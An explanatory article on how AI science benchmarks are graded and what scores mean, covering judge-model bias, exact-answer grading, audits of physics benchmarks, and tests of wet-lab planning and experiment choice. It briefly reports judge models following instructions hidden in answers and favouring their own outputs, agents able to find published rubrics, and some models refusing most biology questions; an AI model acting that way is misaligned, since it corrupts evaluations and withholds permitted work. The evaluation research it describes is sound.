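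In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting rubrics to make them clearer increased agreement among judge models but not their agreement with humans. The models may share a misreading or rely on the same superficial features of an answer, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a mark is correct.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade open-ended legal answers, lists evidence that judge models vary between runs, favour long answers and follow instructions hidden in the text they are marking. It also concludes that a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else. FrontierScience and LifeSciBench both have such rubrics, which is a point in their favour. But even with an impartial judge, a rubric favours long answers if it mostly adds points for things mentioned and rarely deducts any for padding.

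Judge models can also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where running the code shows whether a criterion is met, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the verdicts overall, so the ratio multiplies a small error rate, but it shows that objective criteria don't remove the bias.

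HealthBench's medical conversations have more subjective criteria and no such automatic check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judge models as a reference. GPT-5 rated its own answers about four points too high by that standard, and across all the judges the bias shifted scores by up to ten points. Llama 4 Maverick, however, scored its own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. The bias affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy. On a test of following instructions, combining judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and more reasoning effort didn't help.

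Self-preference matters for FrontierScience because GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as those of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 beat GPT-5.1 on the Research tasks and tied with GPT-5.2. Self-preference could be part of the reason, but nobody has shown that it is, and most of the published criteria concern accuracy, where the bias should be weaker. Regrading the same answers with models from other companies would be a fairly cheap way to check.

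### Exact answers and checkpoints

Every challenge in CritPt, a physics benchmark, ends in an answer that a computer can check without a judge model. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* that wording and format can bias a judge model's grades, especially when the physics is too hard for the model. More than 50 physicists wrote the 71 challenges, each meant to resemble a first research exercise for a junior graduate student.

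The model first solves the problem in its own words, then copies its result into a code template, so that formatting doesn't interfere with its reasoning. A script then compares numbers within a tolerance set by the physicist, tests whether two formulas are algebraically equivalent, or runs the model's code on chosen test cases. If the answer has several parts, all of them must match. The question writers avoided answers a model might guess, such as 0 or ½. Where a question needed a yes or no, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be right.

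CritPt recovers some of the information that all-or-nothing grading loses by breaking each challenge into two to four checkpoints, smaller questions with exact answers of their own. There were 190 in total. The model works through them in order, in one of two set-ups. It either continues from its own earlier answers, mistakes included, or sees the correct answer to each checkpoint before starting the next. These are GPT-5's results from September 2025, averaged over five runs:

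| GPT-5's tools | Full challenges | Checkpoints, using its own earlier answers | Checkpoints, given correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Code | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Code and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |

Giving GPT-5 the correct earlier answers raised its score by only three to five points, which suggests that it usually failed on the current step rather than because of errors carried over from previous ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-5, with both tools, solved 10.0% of the challenges in at least four of the five runs.

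The public example, on detecting errors in a quantum computer, asks for a formula that gives the reliability of a prepared quantum state in terms of the error rate of each operation. Without tools, GPT-5 got this full challenge wrong in all five runs, but it answered the first two checkpoints, which deal with a simpler circuit, correctly every time. The challenge score alone would miss that partial success. With a code interpreter, GPT-5 solved the full challenge in four runs out of five.

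Exact grading can still produce wrong marks. The Yale-led physics audit *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* covered six benchmarks with checkable final answers and traced most of the supposed errors it examined to faulty grading, wrong reference answers or unclear questions. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were real physics mistakes by the model. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

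*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 32% on CritPt. The audit's corrected figure is 94.4%, but the increase reflects an easier way of scoring as well as better answer keys. The corrected figure covers only the 54 challenges that the auditors kept, and it counts a challenge as solved if any of four attempts is right. A model with a 50% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt would score about 94% by that rule.

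Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score listed on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page, 35.7% on the original, uncorrected dataset. CritPt's makers have since revised the dataset, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now uses a hard subset of the new version.

Scores on two exact-answer tests can be as hard to compare as scores from two judges. TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each take a world expert about a day or less. Tabarrok (2026) reported in October, in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, that GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly. According to Sous, it scored no higher on CritPt than GPT-5.6 Sol's 32%. It could search the literature and write code on TheoPhysEval, whereas Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt without agent tools. The problems may also differ in difficulty, and the audit gives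 reason to doubt some of CritPt's answer keys.

Exact answers and checkpoints also take a lot of work to write. A CritPt challenge takes more than 40 hours of expert effort on average, and its checkpoints have to follow one route through the problem. A model can still solve the full challenge by another route, but the checkpoints may not reflect its progress. They may also give away part of the method, since working out which intermediate quantity to calculate can be much of the difficulty.

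Exact grading mostly limits which questions a test can include. Wang and colleagues say that FrontierScience sacrifices the reliability of checkpoints to include more open-ended research tasks. CritPt includes challenges about designing or interpreting experiments, but only ones with final answers that a script can check. Tests built on simulated data can cover a wider range of questions, because their makers know the true answer in advance. A scientist deciding which control to run next, or whether a surprising result is worth following up, usually has several defensible options and no formula to check them against.

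## How far do scores fall from general to specialised reasoning?

FrontierScience measures the fall in scores most directly, because OpenAI ran the same models on self-contained Olympiad problems and on Research tasks. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 solved 77% of the 100 public Olympiad problems but passed only 25% of the 60 public Research tasks, a fall of 52 percentage points. Other comparisons give larger or smaller gaps.

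### FrontierScience's first results

Wang and colleagues tested nine models, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* gives scores on both sets for several of them:

| Model (December 2025) | Olympiad, 100 problems | Research, 60 tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% | 53 |
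| Grok 4 | 66% | 16% | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% | about 11 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad problems, nearly as high as GPT-5.2. On the Research tasks, GPT-5 scored 25%, the same as GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.1, which is newer than GPT-5, scored only about 19%.

The top three models in the table come from three different companies, and each lost about 50 points. GPT-4o lost only about 11, but its general reasoning score was already low. A small gap can mean a model is good at both kinds of task or bad at both.

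The subject affected scores less than the type of task did. Models scored highest in chemistry on both the Olympiad problems and the Research tasks. Physics came second and biology last on the Olympiad problems, and the two swapped places on the Research tasks.

GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting than the other models. Between its lowest and highest settings, its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad problems and from 18% to 25% on the Research tasks. The extra reasoning removed about 30% of the Olympiad failures but only 9% of the Research failures, and the gap between the two scores grew slightly, from 49.5 points to 52. Relative to the starting score, though, the Research gain was larger (39% against 14%). OpenAI's older o3 model did slightly worse on the Research tasks at high effort than at medium.

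### How much could be chance?

With 60 tasks and 30 attempts at each, the standard error of GPT-5.2's 25% score is between about 1 and 5.6 percentage points. It would be highest, at √(0.25 × 0.75/60), if GPT-5.2 always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. Repeated attempts would then add no information, because all the uncertainty would come from which 60 tasks the experts chose. If GPT-5.2 had a 25% chance of passing every task, the 30 attempts at each would reduce the standard error to about one point.

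The standard error of the Olympiad score is at most about 4.2 points, so the standard error of the gap is at most 7 points. The gap is more than seven times that size, so chance can't explain it. Even with a 7-point standard error, the 95% range for the gap runs from about 38 to 66 points.

Differences between models are much less certain. GPT-5 leads GPT-5.1 by about six points on the Research tasks, which is fewer than four of the 60 tasks. With 30 attempts per task, random variation between attempts puts an error of only about 1.4 points on that difference, so GPT-5 does seem to be better on these tasks. But the error from the choice of tasks could be as large as 7.5 points, so GPT-5.1 might well score higher on a different set of 60.

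Comparing two models task by task can reduce this uncertainty, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% (95% interval 48.9% to 58.4%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6% on *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research problems. If both scores had errors of that size and came from separate sets of problems, the six-point difference could easily be luck. A paired test, which uses both models' results on each problem, found the difference significant. It found no significant difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, which scored 51.4%. A paired test on FrontierScience would require each model's results on each task, not just the averages.

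### Has the gap narrowed?

Several systems released in 2026 have scores on both sets of FrontierScience. The Agents-A1 scores below come from Interfaze's *Agents A1*, and the others come from *Argus* (May 2026), a paper about a web-research system of the same name.

| System (2026) | Olympiad | Research | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 79.0% | 40.0% | 39 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 74.0% | 33.4% | 41 |
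| Argus, with eight parallel searchers | 80.0% | 25.0% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0% | 23.3% | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 20.0% | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.0% | 3.3% | 65 |

The best Research score in the table is 15 points above GPT-5.2's, while the best Olympiad score is only three points above. The system with the best Research score has a gap of 39 points between its Olympiad and Research scores, compared with 52 for GPT-5.2. This is probably real progress, but the 15-point difference in Research scores is less than two standard errors if we treat those scores as separate samples. Most of the other systems have gaps at least as wide as GPT-5.2's.

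The test conditions also changed. GPT-5.2 originally answered without web access, whereas the Argus team reran many models with tools for searching and reading web pages. Most of those Research scores match whole numbers of tasks (Claude Opus 4.6's 23.3% is 14 out of 60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20.0% is 12), which suggests that each model had only one attempt at each task. If so, those two models differ by just two tasks.

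Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* also reports uneven numbers of attempts, with eight per Research task for its own model's "Contemplating" mode but only one for Google's Deep Think mode. This doesn't bias either score, but it makes Google's noisier.

How a system organises its work can matter as much as the model it uses. Argus uses "Searchers" to collect evidence from the web and a "Navigator" to arrange it in a graph, find unsupported claims and request more searches. Both use the small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model. A single Searcher scored 72.0% on the Olympiad problems and 5.4% on the Research tasks. Adding the Navigator raised the scores to 75.0% and 13.2%, and running eight Searchers in parallel raised them to 80.0% and 25.0%.

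An agent with web access could also find the 60 Research tasks and their rubrics, which OpenAI published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Meta blocked that site when it tested models with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The same precaution would make sense for FrontierScience.

A high Olympiad score is a poor predictor of performance on the Research tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored only about nine points below GPT-5.2 on the Olympiad problems, but its Research score is equivalent to solving two of the 60 tasks.

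The August report *Apodex 1.1* (2026) ranks its own team of cooperating agents first in a comparison on FrontierScience's Research tasks. Scores for the newest frontier models are harder to find. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists dozens of benchmark results but none for FrontierScience. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the model scored nearly three times as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best system now would probably score above 40% on the Research tasks.

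### The trouble with comparing averages

*SciEvalKit* (2025) describes a toolkit from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that runs many existing science benchmarks through one system. In December 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored close to 90 on general tests, while every model tested scored below 60 on scientific ones. That suggests a fall of roughly 30 points for the best model.

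SciEvalKit's comparison covers far more of science than FrontierScience does, but it is a weaker basis for measuring the gap between general and specialised reasoning. Its 23 benchmarks include questions about medical scans, condensed-matter physics problems, programs that plot astronomical data and tests of hypothesis generation. A low average could therefore come from trouble with images or code as well as with science.

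Answer formats can also create a gap. If a model knows the answer to exactly half the questions on each of two tests and guesses at the rest, it scores 62.5% on a test with four options per question but only 50% on one that requires short written answers. The 12.5-point difference comes from correct guesses on the multiple-choice test.

The choice of tests matters even more. GPT-6 Astra's launch table includes three science benchmarks, on which the model averages 54%: Terminal-Bench-Science (64.6%), LifeSciBench (60.3%) and GeneBench Pro (37.1%). It averages 97.5%, more than 43 points higher, on two tests of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. But it averages 51%, slightly below its science score, on three other tests in the table: AutomationBench, a test of professional work (41.4%), and two programming tests, Terminal-Bench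 4.0 (57.9%) and FrontierCode Main (53.3%). These sets are hand-picked, but so is any collection of "general" tests, and SciEvalKit's gap would change with a different collection.

Bad grading can also make specialised scores look low. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.0% on 100 questions from PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced problems. After the auditors excluded flawed questions and replaced the grader, it scored 94.6% on the remaining 74. On another benchmark, PHYBench, an automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

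GPT-5.6 Sol's published average on CritPt's 70 research-level challenges was 32.3%. Using their own reference solutions and grading, the auditors measured 82.6% on 56 of those challenges before repairing any questions. Those 56 could be easier than the other 14, but even if the model had failed all 14, it would have scored about 66% overall. Much of the apparent fall on this test therefore came from the original grading.

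FrontierScience avoids some of these problems because one organisation wrote both sets under similar rules and used the same judge model. But the sets differ in both task and grading, so the 52-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

### Large differences within science

A single science score can average over differences as large as the gap between general and specialised tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* describes the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), which contains 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Teams of experts took the scenarios from their own research projects, wrote the questions and had colleagues review them. In December 2025, GPT-5 averaged 0.658 across the scenarios, compared with 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. This fall of about 20 points is much smaller than the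 fall on FrontierScience.

GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials. It scored only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a record of how its atoms respond in a magnetic field. Both are tasks for chemists, so a user could learn little about either from a single chemistry score.

Some of the spread must be due to chance, because the scenarios average only 26 questions each. If GPT-5 were equally good at all 43 scenarios and each had 26 questions, chance alone would spread its scores from about 0.45 to 0.86. Its 0.85 on retrosynthesis falls just inside that range, but its 0.23 on reading these spectra is far below it, so that weakness is almost certainly real.

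More reasoning also had uneven effects. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 1.00 on questions about a rule of thumb for whether people can take a drug by mouth, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.65. But raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high barely improved its results, and GPT-5 did worse than the older o3 in eight scenarios.

High scores on SDE's questions did not always lead to good results on its eight longer projects, in which a model proposes hypotheses, runs computational tests and revises its ideas. GPT-5 scored high on the retrosynthesis questions but, like other models, did poorly when it had to plan complete synthesis routes, because the routes it proposed didn't work. On another project, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best metal compounds among millions of possibilities, even though they had done badly on related questions. This may be because a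 search over many candidates gives a model feedback that a one-off question doesn't.

LifeSciBench has more tasks and a similar spread. In June 2026, GPT-Rosalind's overall pass rate was 36.1%, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5. With 750 tasks, each rate has a standard error of less than two points, so the ten-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of the laboratory-to-patient "translation" tasks, compared with 36.8% for GPT-5.5. It passed only 30.7% of the tasks in design, optimisation and prediction, and 30.3% of those in analysis. Its highest pass rate was 71.1%, in scientific communication, where GPT-5.5 reached 56.3%. But that category has only nine tasks, so each is worth 11 percentage points, and the standard error of GPT-Rosalind's score could be as high as 15 points. OpenAI urges caution about this result.

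Newer LifeSciBench scores are hard to interpret. In its launch table, OpenAI lists 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a version called "Gold v1", without saying whether these are pass rates or mean rubric scores. GPT-Rosalind had a mean rubric score of 57.6% in June, so the new figures are a big improvement if they are pass rates but hardly any if they are mean scores. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have no score because they refused most of the questions, so a score would mainly have measured their willingness to discuss biology.

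More recent models show the same unevenness in materials science. Their scores in *FrontierMat* range from 32.2% to 65.2% across functional domains. Extra training for the field raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small general-purpose model, from 36.7% to 55.4% on the same problems, level with GPT-6 Astra.

### What would an expert score?

GPT-5.2 scored 25% on the Research tasks, but nobody knows how far below an expert's score that is. The gap to experts can be much smaller than the gap to a perfect score. On GPQA, GPT-4 scored 61 points below perfect but only 31 below the human experts.

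Specialists might pass 90% of FrontierScience's Research tasks, or they might pass only 40%, because a sound answer can miss the pass mark by leaving out steps that the rubric rewards. If they pass 40%, GPT-5.2 would be 15 points behind them and might already be ahead of scientists from neighbouring fields.

Science olympiads have human scores to compare against, which makes models' results much easier to interpret. *ScienceArena* (August 2026), which compared models on 13 olympiad-style exams, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 29.45 out of 30 points on the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly above the best human theory score. The best models also beat the human winner's score on the 2023 biology olympiad but remained well behind the winner in chemistry. The contestants are secondary-school students, so these results don't show how models compare with working scientists.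 The exams were also public before some of the models came out, so contamination may have raised their scores.

Wang and colleagues suggest combining specialists' answers into a consensus baseline. That would be useful, but a consensus of several experts is a higher standard than one expert's answers. GPT-5.2's 25% is an average over separate attempts, so the closest human equivalent is the average score of individual experts. A consensus baseline would be a better comparison for a system like Argus, which combines the work of several searchers.

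The experts would also need three to five hours per task, so having three experts attempt each of the 60 public tasks would take at least 540 to 900 hours in total. No expert could attempt a task they had written or reviewed. They would also need the same web access as the model, and the organisers would have to make sure that nobody used a language model.

Grading the human answers fairly may be harder than collecting them. Experts often skip steps they find obvious, while models tend to write everything out. Because the rubrics give points for written steps, the instructions should specify how much working to show, without revealing the rubric. Human graders should also mark a sample of both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them, in case the judge model gives higher scores to the way models write.

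A second group with PhDs in neighbouring fields would be worth the extra cost. Scientists often need help with a topic just outside their speciality, and the useful comparison for them is between the model's answer and the one they could have worked out themselves.

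## Can a wet-lab plan be judged without running the experiment?

A wet-lab plan can be only partly judged without running the experiment. A scientist who reads the plan can spot a missing control or a measurement that comes too late, but can't be sure that the plan would work or that a different one would fail. Researchers still grade plans on paper because running the experiments takes so many resources. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* that wet-lab tests of language models require prohibitive amounts of expertise, time and equipment.

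A wet-lab plan is hard to judge on paper partly because several plans may be good. To find out whether a protein causes a disease, one biologist might block the protein in sick cells and another might add it to healthy ones, and both could learn something useful. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to find and to verify. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* notes that AI's progress has been most visible in fields such as mathematics, where people can check an idea without a physical experiment.

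Written protocols leave out practical know-how. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal, who co-founded the laboratory software company Benchling, describes how scientists start from a published protocol and adapt it to their own instruments and supplies by trial and error. A plan can therefore match a published protocol closely and still fail in another laboratory.

A plan that does well in simulation can do badly with real equipment. On AISLE, a benchmark that connects models to automated laboratories, GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 for optimising recipes in simulation and 16.5 in real experiments, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports a considerable gap between models' performance on digital benchmarks and in wet labs.

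Missing know-how is only part of the reason. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of Active Site's trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. An expert could have caught at least some of those mistakes by reading the advice, which is somewhat encouraging for written tests.

### Comparing a plan with a reference

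The simplest way to grade a plan is to compare it with one that scientists have already accepted. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) does this in SGI-Bench, a benchmark that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in December 2025. It covers ten fields and follows a research project through four stages: searching the literature, proposing an idea, doing an experiment and interpreting the results. More than 100 people with master's degrees or doctorates wrote its 1,263 questions from material that scientists supplied. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 33.8 out of 100.

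Most of the experiment questions ask the model to complete scientific code, but 68 are about wet-lab work. For these, the model receives a description of the experiment and a pool of permitted actions. It has to choose actions, put them in order and fill in their parameters, such as a temperature or an amount. Nobody carries out the plan. The score is the average of two measures, both based on a single reference workflow. Parameter accuracy is the share of parameters that match the reference. Sequence similarity measures the order of the steps:

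*S* = 1 − *D* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Here *n* is the number of steps and *D* is the number of pairs of steps that appear in the opposite order from the reference. Identical orders score 1 and a complete reversal scores 0.

This formula can give a good plan a lower score than a bad one. Suppose an experiment has three steps to prepare sample A, three to prepare sample B and a final step that compares them. The seven steps form 21 pairs. If the reference prepares A first and a model prepares B first, nine pairs are in the opposite order and the plan scores 57%, although the science is the same. If a model instead swaps the last two steps of the reference, so that it compares the samples before B is ready, only one pair is out of order and the plan scores 95%, although its result may be worthless.

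The SGI-Bench team tried to prevent the first kind of mistake by having scientists remove questions with more than one right answer. This works well for numerical answers, but to confirm that a workflow has only one right answer, a reviewer would have to think of every acceptable order of steps and every acceptable substitute for each parameter.

The wet-lab scores are low, and some of the strongest models did worst. The table compares them with scores for proposing research ideas, another part of SGI-Bench:

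| Model (December 2025) | Wet-lab planning | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 37.9 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 17.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 | 16.3 | 55.4 |

GPT-5 ranked first of 24 models for ideas but third from last for wet-lab planning, 15 points behind the much older GPT-4o. With 68 tasks, the standard error of that difference is at most about seven points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 may be worse at this kind of planning. It may also write more elaborate plans, which would differ more from the reference whether or not they would work.

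Adversarial filtering could also have contributed, because it tends to lower the scores of the models used for it. The team removed draft questions that more than half of six strong models answered correctly. The paper names four of the six (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2), and all four scored below GPT-4o on the wet-lab tasks.

Sequence similarity alone was even lower than the combined scores suggest. The best model reached about 35.5%, while the correct steps in random order would average 50%. The formula assumes that a plan has the same steps as the reference, so the low scores probably come mostly from steps that models added or left out. The paper reports both kinds of error, along with steps in the wrong order. The measure therefore depends heavily on which steps a model chose, and competent scientists can disagree about those.

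An expert could reject some of the plans without running them. One reference workflow called for blood samples at several times to follow how patients' immune cells changed during cancer treatment. OpenAI's o4-mini planned a single blood sample, which can't show a change over time. Rubrics seem better suited to this task than a reference sequence, because a rubric can require repeated samples without fixing the order of the other steps.

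SGI-Bench has a similar problem when it grades research ideas. Experts write a template of the steps that a workable method should follow, and half of an idea's feasibility score is its similarity to that template. The other half comes from judge models, which compare the idea with an expert's. GPT-5 scored 76.1 for novelty and 85.7 for detail but only 18.9 for feasibility, where no model scored above 22.9. The paper concludes that models leave out the details needed to carry out their ideas. That is plausible, but a method different enough from earlier work to score well for novelty could also score badly for feasibility, even if it worked well, because it didn't resemble an accepted workflow.

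### Using records of what worked

A reference answer is more convincing if it has already worked in a laboratory. For BenchBench-Protocol, Benchling and a group of scientific experts studied thousands of real experiments and identified the changes scientists had made to make their protocols work. Several experts reviewed each change before the team turned it into a task. The model must troubleshoot or improve a protocol, as the original scientists did.

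Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, GPT-5.6 scored 47.1% and the open-source Kimi K3 scored 45.7%. Singhal says models often gave answers that sounded sensible but ignored how experiments behave. They accepted a measurement without accounting for calibration, or treated a sample as pure when the evidence showed it wasn't. They also missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

These look like real mistakes rather than differences of taste. Still, a record of one successful fix doesn't show that other fixes would have failed. If a sample spoiled because it was too warm for too long, the scientist might have solved the problem by working faster, but a model that suggested keeping the sample cold might also be right. Singhal acknowledges that part of the work is to separate one laboratory's habits from sound scientific reasoning. The expert reviews should help with that if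 the experts ask whether other answers are acceptable as well as whether the recorded one is.

Benchling also has a commercial interest in the results. It serves more than 1,300 biotechnology companies, and in the announcement it offers to help them evaluate and improve AI. A benchmark showing that models are useful but could improve a lot is good advertising for that service, though this doesn't make the scores wrong.

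### Reading the raw data

Scientists usually start planning the next experiment by interpreting the results of the last one. That interpretation is easier to grade than the plan itself, because a sample in an image either is or isn't the one the scientist was looking for. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026 to test this skill with 100 routine tasks. OpenAI argues that earlier benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may hide the ambiguity of everyday results.

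OpenAI built the tasks with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, using material from real experiments. The tasks include microscope images, instrument readings, gels, which separate DNA fragments by size, and plates of bacterial colonies. The model has to interpret the data, identify errors and assess whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion.

At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard error of the 23-point difference is at most about seven points, so the improvement is almost certainly real. It is also large for two successive models, which suggests that poor reading of raw data isn't a fixed limit of language models.

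The remaining errors could still spoil an experiment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw two different patterns on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, its count of colonies on a plate was about 12% too high. That figure understates the problem because the model missed some real colonies and also counted empty spots. On a plate with 100 colonies, missing 10 and counting 22 empty spots would produce the same 12% error.

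According to DeepTech, OpenAI warns that higher scores don't mean a model can make reliable decisions in a laboratory, and that models still need to improve at interpreting images, checking controls and using the experiment's context. Tests that describe earlier results in words miss most errors in these skills, because someone has already read the images correctly. A model could do well on such a test but choose the wrong next step in a laboratory because it misread a gel.

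### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) tests agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. It comes from Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers, and is unrelated to LAB-Bench or its successor, LABBench2. Each task gives an agent the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, but not the laboratory's interpretation or what it decided. The instructions don't indicate which records matter.

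The agent has to commit to a next step, and 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria compare its answer with what the laboratory decided. Gamow reworked any task that a model passed trivially, and biologists checked all of them. Each of five agents attempted each task once, using its developer's own software:

| Agent (September 2026) | Mean share of criteria met | 95% interval | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
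| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% | 35 minutes |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% | 14 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% | 4.5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% | 13 minutes |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied, although Opus took seven times as long. Google's low score is for Flash, its smaller and cheaper line, so it is weak evidence of how well Google's best models would do.

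The agents tended to fail on the same things. No agent met 182 of the 406 criteria, while all five met only 31. Reilly and colleagues sorted the criteria by what they ask for, and found that agents were much better at describing evidence than at acting on it:

| What the criterion asks for | Met, across the five agents | Criteria that no agent met |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
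| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Read or calculate a quantity | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

Thirteen criteria were about which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that models can interpret experiments but can't choose between them. Their breakdown of the same criteria by skill suggests a slightly different conclusion, that the agents have more trouble proposing and ranking experiments than making decisions in general. GPT-6 Astra met 52% of the 23 criteria on a task's core decision, and the five agents averaged about 34%, a little above their overall average of 31.5%. On the 70 criteria for experiment design, the best agent met 9% and the average was about 4%. Without those 70 criteria, GPT-6 Astra's score would rise from 41% to about 49%.

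The evidence on design is also limited. Only 61 of the 406 criteria belong to tasks that Gamow classifies as design tasks, and at 20 to 22 criteria per task, that is three tasks. An agent that proposes a different experiment from the recorded one may also lose every point for the recorded experiment's controls, measurements and place in the sequence.

A simulation gives some independent support for the idea that choosing experiments is the weak point. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) gave agents a year to experiment in four simulated greenhouse compartments and then recommend a way to control the climate. Across 48 sites, three low-cost language models ended up near a standard grower's setting. Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past results to choose the next trial, started from that setting and did clearly better.

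Feng then applied other methods to the evidence each agent had collected, but the resulting recommendations were not significantly better. This suggests that the agents did worse mainly because of where they started and which experiments they tried. The agents also planted in two synchronised batches, so they couldn't use measurements from the season to change what they planted. A simulation makes this comparison possible because it can score any policy the agent might have chosen, whereas laboratory records cover only what was done. But Feng didn't test the strongest models, and a greenhouse climate is a narrower problem than drug discovery.

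### Did the models already know?

Reilly and colleagues worried that some of their criteria might be impossible to meet. They took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra towards evidence that it already had, without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five decisions right. Its scores on the whole tasks also rose:

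| Task | Original score | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments on drug response | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Candidate coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Evidence on DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of sample preparation | 35% | 40% |

In the drug-response task, one of four compounds that kill cells had set off an unusually strong early signal. Nobody had tested whether the signal helped to kill the cells or just accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed a suitable test but ranked it second. The hint was to "rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander". In the sample-preparation task, all five agents judged the options by the highest point of a graph. GPT-6 Astra received a hint to consider the graph's whole shape.

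Reilly and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was "latent", meaning the model had it but didn't reliably use it. The drug-response result fits this conclusion well, because the agents had already designed the test the laboratory preferred. The hint contained no biological facts, so the biology in the improved answer must have come from the model or the records.

The team tested each hint only once, but luck probably doesn't explain the result. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50% chance of getting each decision right without any hint, it would get all five right about 3% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, because five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. The team also chose decisions that GPT-6 Astra had just failed, so some improvement on a second attempt was likely even without hints. A few more runs with and without the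 hints would settle this.

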